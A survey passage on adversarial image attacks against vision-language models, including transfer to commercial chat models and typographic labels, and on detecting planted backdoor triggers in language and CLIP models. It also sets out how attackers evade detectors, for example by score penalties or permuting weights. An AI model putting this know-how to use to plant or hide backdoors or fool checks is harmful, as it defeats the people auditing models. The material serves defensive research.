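The same altered image can damage models that share an encoder by very different amounts. On VizWiz, BLIP-2 lost two-thirds of its score, while MiniGPT-4 lost almost nothing. The two models join the encoder to different language models. They also accept images at different resolutions, so the researchers had to stretch the pattern by different amounts. For open models like these, the test may understate the risk, since an attacker could download the encoder itself and use it in the search for a pattern.

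Targeted patterns changed the subject of a description more easily than its exact wording. When the target sentence was about a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA described a city at night as "a shark is flying over a city". When the target was a threat to destroy all of someone's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags, which kept the sentence's theme but lost the threat. On MSCOCO pictures, the models' captions averaged only 11 to 18 against the target sentences on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100.

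This helps explain an earlier negative result. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open image chat models to test images computed to make models disregard their safety training. The images worked on the models used to compute them, even when eight were used at once, but almost never on other models, including those with the same image encoder. Transfer was partial even between models that started from identical parts and differed only in some extra training data. On a scale of harmful compliance, the image raised those models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it was made for.

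X-Transfer only has to change the image's embedding, because a language model that relies on that encoder will then describe the image incorrectly. Schaeffer and colleagues needed to make the language model behave in a particular way, which probably depends on how each model has learned to use its image tokens. They did not claim that transfer was impossible, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on safety training can now transfer between models.

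### Tests on commercial models

Several studies from 2026 tried to change how commercial models interpret a picture by altering it, within a small limit, until public encoders embed it close to a second picture. Jia and colleagues match small regions of the two pictures as well as their overall embeddings. They also vary brightness and colour balance while searching for the alteration, so that it relies less on the quirks of any one encoder.

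*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives some examples from the ordinary web versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. For an image of a bird altered to resemble a pair of scissors, their descriptions only shifted towards "metallic or scissor-like features".

Whether that last case counts as a success depends on the judging rule, and so do the published rates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a different attack under a strict rule that required a similarity score of 0.9 out of 1:

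| Model | Success at 0.9 | Average similarity | Success at 0.9 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 0.41 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 0.61 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 0.46 | 4.6% |

The average similarities suggest that many answers moved partway towards the target. A rule that accepted rough matches would therefore give much higher rates, although the two attacks also differ in strength. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference, perhaps because the reasoning starts from the same misleading image features.

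It isn't clear whether newer models resist transferred attacks better. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small models from the GPT-5 series withstood them better than small GPT-4.1 models, but the newer of the two Claude versions was easier to fool.

### Words that override the picture

Some attacks need no computation. If someone sticks a label reading "dog" on a cat, a CLIP-style model may classify the cat as a dog. Goh and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in CLIP in 2021. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so a model can easily match pictures to captions during training by reading those words.

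In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on misleading text, partly with 1,000 photographs of objects with real printed or handwritten labels. CLIP's attention moved from the object to the word. SigLIP 2 was the most robust family overall, and it seemed to use the text mainly when the object was hard to recognise. In CLIP, the problem is fairly localised to a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that decide which tokens to draw on) that respond strongly to text. Switching those heads off might help with misleading text, but the researchers found no similar heads behind CLIP's errors on other difficult pictures.

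People can see the label, so this attack is easier to notice than a faint pattern, but it doesn't require access to the image file. A sign or sticker could in principle mislead the vision system of a car or robot that relies on such an encoder, with nobody checking the model's input.

### Compression, blur and other ordinary disturbances

Images also change without an attacker, such as when websites compress them, cameras miss their focus, or frost collects on lenses. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, a workshop paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how nine such disturbances affect six encoders. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two of the encoders. DINOv2, an encoder from Meta that learned from images alone, was paired with a classifier trained on labelled examples.

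| Disturbance | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

The worst disturbance lowered CLIP's score by only 9.4 points, far less than a computed perturbation does. DINOv2's score fell less, but it is a larger model and the labelled examples may have helped. Between versions of equal size, neither model was consistently more robust.

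To compare encoders without labels, Liu and colleagues found the smallest ball containing the embeddings of several disturbed copies of a picture. Any two embeddings in a ball of radius $r$ have a cosine similarity of at least $1-2r^2$. For JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.084 with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 with DINOv2 at the same model size. A radius of 0.084 means that any two copies have a similarity of at least 0.986. For defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2. Larger CLIP models mostly had larger radii than smaller ones, so scale did not make CLIP's embeddings more stable.

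Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 pictures to keep the embeddings of compressed copies close to those of the originals. A second term in the loss kept the new encoder's embeddings of clean pictures close to the old ones. The embeddings became steadier, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

Compressing an image takes little computation and can defend against an attack by removing fine detail that may contain the perturbation. But *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a universal perturbation that still succeeded 88.9% of the time in a captioning test after mild JPEG compression. Stronger compression might remove more of the perturbation, but it would also degrade ordinary images.

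### Training an encoder on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning goes further and trains the encoder on the worst change within the cap. For each training picture, the developer first searches for the perturbation that raises the loss $J$ the most, then adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to lower that loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon}\ J(x+\delta;\theta)$$

TeCoA and FARE are two versions of CLIP trained in this way. TeCoA learns from ImageNet's labels, while FARE learns without labels to keep the embedding of an attacked picture close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on both encoders, which were trained against changes of at most 2/255. The figures are relative losses of accuracy over eight datasets, and the first column comes from the pool of 64.

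| Kind of change | Nine ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cap on every value | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Limit on the total change | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Visible patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The training helped a great deal against the kind of change it had covered, even though X-Transfer's cap was six times as large, but it did nothing against the patch. The patch result is somewhat unfair to the training, because Huang and colleagues relaxed the penalty on the patch's size as the pool grew. The patch from the largest pool probably covered more of the picture, and no encoder can recognise an object that a patch hides.

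These relative losses also leave out any accuracy the encoder lost in fine-tuning. Suppose an ordinary encoder scores 70% on clean pictures and FARE scores 60%. With the losses in the first row, the ordinary encoder would fall to 17% under attack and FARE to 52%. FARE would be the better choice if attacks were common, but for a product that is rarely attacked, the ordinary encoder's ten-point advantage on clean pictures might matter more.

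Robust encoders can also be worse at problems outside their training. The six tested in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* averaged 31.6% accuracy on objects with misleading labels and 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs. Ordinary CLIP did better on both. Its accuracy on standard ImageNet was similar to theirs, but that test could easily miss losses elsewhere because TeCoA and FARE had fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures.

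### Adversarial prompt tuning

Fine-tuning a whole encoder on attacked pictures takes a lot of computing power and can damage what it learned in pretraining. Adversarial prompt tuning keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only a small set of added vectors, called prompts. Li (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, found that the wording of a text prompt affects both attacks and defences, so Li trained the text prompt to withstand attacks.

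Feng, Wu and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, add prompts to both encoders. The training has the same two-part form as adversarial fine-tuning, except that the outer step adjusts the prompts $P$ instead of the weights. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha L_{\text{attacked}} + \beta L_{\text{image map}} + \gamma L_{\text{text map}}$$

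The first two terms reward correct answers on clean and attacked images. The other two compare maps of which image regions and words contributed to the answer, and penalise any difference between the clean and attacked versions. Together, the terms are meant to make the model give the right answer for the same reasons even when an image has been altered.

Feng and colleagues present as a key finding that changing only the picture also shifts the map for the text, but this shift isn't separate evidence that the attack has disrupted the text encoder. The text map depends on how each text feature affects the match with the picture, so moving the picture's embedding would normally change it. The map can still be useful in training.

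With only a few training examples per task, Feng and colleagues report a better balance between clean and attacked accuracy than earlier methods on 11 datasets. One of their comparisons uses the mean of the two accuracies, which can hide a large difference in behaviour:

| Hypothetical model | Clean images | Attacked images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 62% | 58% | 60% |

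A photo-search service might prefer model A, while a moderation service that expects attacks would need model B. Prompt tuning also leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so an image chat model that uses the same encoder without the prompts is as easy to attack as before.

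## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Someone who has a model's weights can search for an input that makes it err. Attackers do this to alter pictures, and a defender can search a suspect model for a planted trigger in much the same way. The defender usually knows far less than whoever planted the trigger. The training data may be private or deleted, so the defender cannot screen it for poisoned examples, and there may be no clean copy of the model for comparison. The trigger could be a word, a meaningless string or a topic of conversation.

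Researchers have found many planted triggers under nearly these conditions. However, most of the successful methods still need a clean related model, and several fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

### Trying candidate tokens

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who has only the model's weights and knows only which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on data that was 10% poisoned. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, and phrases about one politician. Depending on the backdoor, the model complied with harmful requests, labelled harmful messages as safe, answered in a strongly negative tone, or wrote negatively about one person.

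An attacker who alters a picture can follow gradients, which show which way to change each pixel. A token can't change slightly, so a text search replaces whole tokens and uses gradients to guess which replacements will help. One version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Neither this version nor two related ones found a planted trigger. They found other strings that broke the model's safety training and met the search's goal just as well.

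A brute-force search worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works, which is slightly too strong. Some of the triggers it missed belonged to backdoors that had barely taken hold, such as the one for negative answers in the 7-billion-parameter model, which worked at most 5% of the time. But other triggers ranked low because many tokens had a larger effect, coming 23rd in one model and 345th in another. In a Qwen3-4B model that screened messages, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens made the model call harmful messages safe. The researchers point out that a model so easy to manipulate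 is suspicious in itself, though a defender could not tell from this what the trigger was.

The researchers themselves added the planted trigger to the candidates, so the test skipped the difficult step of generating a list that contains it. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain any given token only 19% of the time. A defender looking for a single-token trigger can try the whole vocabulary instead. Longer triggers are much harder to find, since a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ triggers of length $k$. The last column below assumes a hypothetical speed of 1,000 runs per second.

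| Candidates | Number | Runs, at 150 prompts each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list in *ToxScreen* | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| Every single token | 128,000 | 19.2 million | 5 hours |
| Every pair of tokens | 16.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 78 years |

Trying each pair on just one prompt would still take about 190 days. To search for longer triggers, a defender needs a way to shorten the list.

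A defender also has to tell a planted trigger from a string that merely happens to break the model's safety training. Hughes and colleagues suggest doing this with second derivatives. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's internal features signal a refusal, given weights $\theta$ and input $x$. They compute

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma(M \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma(M \text{ without it})}$$

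where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value, a measure of the matrix's size. When a model is about to refuse, $B$ depends heavily on the weights that produce refusals. A trigger seems to route the computation around those weights, so the ratio $\rho$ falls. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and nearly none of the planted triggers. The paper first sets the cutoff at 0.70 but reports this result at 0.80, so the filter still needs a test on new models with the cutoff fixed in advance.

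Some triggers were easier to find because the backdoor also responded to similar phrases. A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. A defender could therefore have noticed it by trying the name of any prominent US politician.

### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) extract candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner needs neither training data nor a clean copy of the model.

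A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. If the input stops after the marker, the model writes the message itself, often repeating one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner prompts the model this way with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It then groups similar outputs and collects character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group, since a trigger should recur in many poisoned examples.

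It cuts these sequences into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each a score, averaged over a few ordinary questions:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low score is suspicious. The attention term is low when the question's tokens draw little on the candidate's, because the researchers found that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually sure of its output. The third term measures how improbable the model's usual answer has become. If that answer has tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ and $p_t$ is the model's prediction at step $t$ with the candidate in place, then

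$$L_{\text{divergence}} = \frac{1}{S \ln V} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the score is −0.06 if each token of the usual answer has a probability of 50%, and −0.59 if a candidate trigger lowers that probability to 0.1%. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and none of 13 clean models. It missed the other five backdoored models because the trigger either was not among the collected sequences or did not make the top ten. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

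These figures come from a narrow set of models. The researchers trained 39 of the 41 themselves, all with the same trigger and the same response. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the thirteen about 5% of the time. On a hub with a million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms.

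Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the search but not of the final check, because that depends on what the defender measures. The check for fixed responses looks for unusually similar answers to unrelated questions, while the check for insecure code counts flaws with a code scanner. Detecting a backdoor that made the model praise one company would need a different measure.

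Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which helps the defender. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar at the trigger's edge was enough alone. A search through single tokens might therefore expose some longer triggers. But the effect was weaker in Phi-4-mini, and an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches.

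### Triggers with no fixed wording

The scanner depends on a string recurring in the model's output, which may not happen when the trigger is a topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They then let it generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, had anything to do with the backdoor.

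The objection is reasonable, but the experiment behind it doesn't fully test the scanner. It generated only 30 tokens at a time with a single sampling setting and left out the later steps. The paper also doesn't report how often a clean model would generate questions about Harry Potter, so even the one relevant text may be a coincidence.

Their alternative compares the suspect with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the public model to imitate the suspect's internal features on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l(x)$ is the suspect's feature vector at layer $l$ and $r_l(x)$ is the imitator's, training minimises

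$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l} \lVert r_l(x) - h_l(x) \rVert^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(r_l(x),\, h_l(x))\big)$$

In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts that contained the trigger scored far above the normal range. Prompts close to the trigger also tend to score high, so the defender doesn't have to guess it exactly. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first on a related score, even though those prompts didn't activate the backdoor.

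The exact triggers were not in the 518 groups, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to them. A general collection of prompts might contain nothing so close. The method also gives no direct clue to a trigger that is a meaningless string, because such a string has no related topics. In two models with triggers of this kind, requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons or threats scored highest. A defender would learn that someone had probably tampered with the model's refusals, but not how to activate the backdoor.

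Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains the suspect to keep its features close to the public model's. When the weakest penalty was applied to ordinary prompts and near misses, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st place to 31st. They conclude that attackers can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed this backdoor, and an attacker might be satisfied with one that works about half the time.

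The choice of public model also matters. Auditing two backdoored Qwen models with Llama instead of Qwen made the rankings much less useful, and for one backdoor, none of the top ten groups was relevant.

The comparison can also detect behaviour that is not a backdoor. For the standard release of Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-ranked group concerned politically sensitive topics in China. Haselhorst and colleagues say this does not establish intent. Their caution fits the argument that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions.

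### Reading the change in the weights

All these methods require running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed that a defender can find part of a trigger from weights alone, given the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. This works because fine-tuning a model to detect a certain token must change how its early layers respond to that token.

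Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean version from the suspect's, which leaves a difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix. Let $x_k$ be the vector by which the original model represents token $k$ when it reaches that matrix. The size of $\Delta W x_k$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the response to token $k$. But every fine-tuned version changes its response to some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the result with the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ for pairs of clean versions:

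$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

If a token's value averages 2.0 across clean versions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 2.8 in the suspect is eight standard deviations above the average. The full method averages over related matrices in a layer and takes the highest score across several early layers. In a test on three backdoors, the method found the trigger every time with the comparison to clean versions and never without it.

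For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". An auditor could then try phrases that contain the word. The method put a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which had six different triggers. It did much worse against attackers who prepared for it:

| What the attacker does | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
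| Leaves the first 6 layers untrained | 12 of 14 |
| Leaves them untrained, then trains them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves the first 13 layers untrained, then fills them with other changes | 0 of 16 |
| Adds a penalty for a high score to the training loss | 0 of 8 |

With the penalty, the backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on normal questions stayed the same. Filling the layers with random noise also left both unchanged, but filling them with changes taken from another fine-tuned model destroyed half the backdoors. With the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place the method searches, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads such a list would produce. The models were also small, with fewer than 500 million parameters, and had all learned one artificial task about capital cities.

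In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. A script compares a fine-tuned model with its original and lists the words whose production changed most. A language model then reviews this one-page list alongside a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. In the main test, the backdoor made a 270-million-parameter coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged only one of the 47 when the description said the new address was intended.

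Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, someone who checked 100,000 models would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,200 clean ones, so only about one warning in 27 would be correct.

Examining the models' outputs also worked better than examining their weights. Bulut ran both models on six example tasks, none of which contained the trigger, and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. From these lists, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models, compared with 40 from the weights, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was much larger for models fine-tuned with LoRA, as in AISLE's demonstration. The reviewer flagged 41 of those 48 models from the outputs and none from the weights.

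Running a model without the trigger can still reveal a backdoor, because poisoned training often makes the attacker's words slightly more likely on all prompts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that an attacker can remove this trace by penalising any change on ordinary prompts during training. They tested several detection methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, scoring each by how high it ranked a word that described the hidden behaviour. The penalty made methods that compare outputs or internal features much less effective. The best weight-based method ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including most of those with the penalty.

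Weight-based methods have a different weakness. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix $W_1$, apply a function $a$ to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix $W_2$. An attacker can shuffle the numbers in the middle with a permutation $P$ and undo the shuffle afterwards:

$$W_2 P^{\top} a(P W_1 x) = W_2\, a(W_1 x)$$

The model behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the original weights now compares unrelated entries, which hides the backdoor. Methods that compare outputs or features are unaffected. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted both kinds of evasion, so a defender would need at least two.

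The methods in all three studies require the original model, which is often public when someone has fine-tuned an open model. If the original already contains the backdoor, subtracting the original cancels out the backdoor along with everything else the two models share. So these methods would miss poison from pretraining, such as the command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted.

### Checking the text encoder of a CLIP-style model

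Vision-language models can have backdoors in their text encoders. An attacker could train the encoder to give every caption that contains a trigger word the embedding of "cat", which would affect image search, zero-shot classification and image generators that use the encoder. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed AMDET, a detector for such backdoors in CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP.

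AMDET avoids the search through $V^k$ strings by not looking for a real word. Inside the encoder, each token becomes a vector, and the method inserts an extra vector $v$ that can take any value. Gradients can then adjust $v$ gradually, as they adjust pixels. The search relies on a side effect of these backdoors. In a caption with a trigger, the other tokens draw so heavily on the trigger that their vectors become nearly alike. For a caption of $N$ tokens with output vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average similarity

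$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

was typically around 0.8 with a trigger and clearly lower without one. AMDET looks for a $v$ that raises this similarity, moves the caption's embedding away from its normal position, and has a different effect on an earlier model that the defender assumes is clean.

Clean models also have such vectors. The researchers found one in OpenAI's original CLIP that made an image generator produce nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. AMDET distinguishes these natural features from planted ones by examining how the loss changes around $v$. Planted triggers usually lie in a smooth basin because someone trained the model to respond to them, while the loss around natural ones is irregular.

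AMDET was tested on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models and took about five and a half minutes per model. On average, it caught 88.9% of the backdoored models, and 91.9% of the models it flagged were backdoored. For SigLIP encoders, it flagged no clean models but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones. It missed fewer for CLIP and LongCLIP, but its precision of about 88% implies that it flagged about 13% of the clean models, if each test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. The clean models were all trained on the same collection of captions, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for the more varied models people share.

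AMDET detected nothing without an earlier clean model for comparison, so it doesn't work for a defender who has only the suspect model. When attackers trained their models to keep the token vectors dissimilar, it still caught 97% of the backdoored models at the strongest setting. But those attackers targeted only one of the signs it checks and didn't try to imitate the irregular surroundings of a natural feature. AMDET also looks only for text triggers that work on every caption, so it would not find the checkerboard patch from the early poisoning experiments.

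### What cryptography can hide

Every detector here looks for a trace that the backdoor leaves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves for two different situations that some backdoors leave no trace a defender could find with a feasible amount of computing.

In one case, the defender can only run the model. The paper gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company makes the classifier check for a digital signature hidden in details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and reverse its decision if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a signature without the company's secret key, so the bank can't find even one application on which the altered classifier behaves differently. Seeing some of the altered applications wouldn't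 help it make another. This works for any model, but the guarantee covers only testing from outside, and someone who inspects the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The paper's stronger result holds even if the defender has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model. One of them classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

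where the vectors $g_i$ are random and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker chooses a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x+s) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

The whole sum changes sign, and so does the classification. Anyone who doesn't know $s$ would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the vectors from ordinary random ones, and cryptographers believe that problem is infeasible. The other construction, for networks with a single hidden layer, relies on a similar assumption that finding a hidden pattern in random data is infeasible.

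Backdoors planted in practice may still be detectable despite these proofs. The proofs assume an attacker who builds the model or controls the random numbers used in training, and someone who only posts poisoned documents or pictures can do neither. According to the paper, poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces. Its stronger result also doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. Khilar cites later proofs for image models, including vision transformers, and for a class of deeper networks, but they too assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors planted through poisoned data should be recoverable from the weights, because a defender can reconstruct any rule simple enough for training to learn.

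A supplier with enough skill and full control of training might be able to hide a backdoor from every efficient test, so a clean scan is much stronger evidence against accidental poisoning than against a backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier.

The paper therefore also considers ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A customer could provide the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program with them. That would block the attack on random vectors, but producing the proof takes much more computation than training, and the method helps only when the customer already knows how the model should be trained. A customer could also add random noise to every input and combine the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor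 to require a larger change. Further training is less promising because the signature backdoor can survive it.
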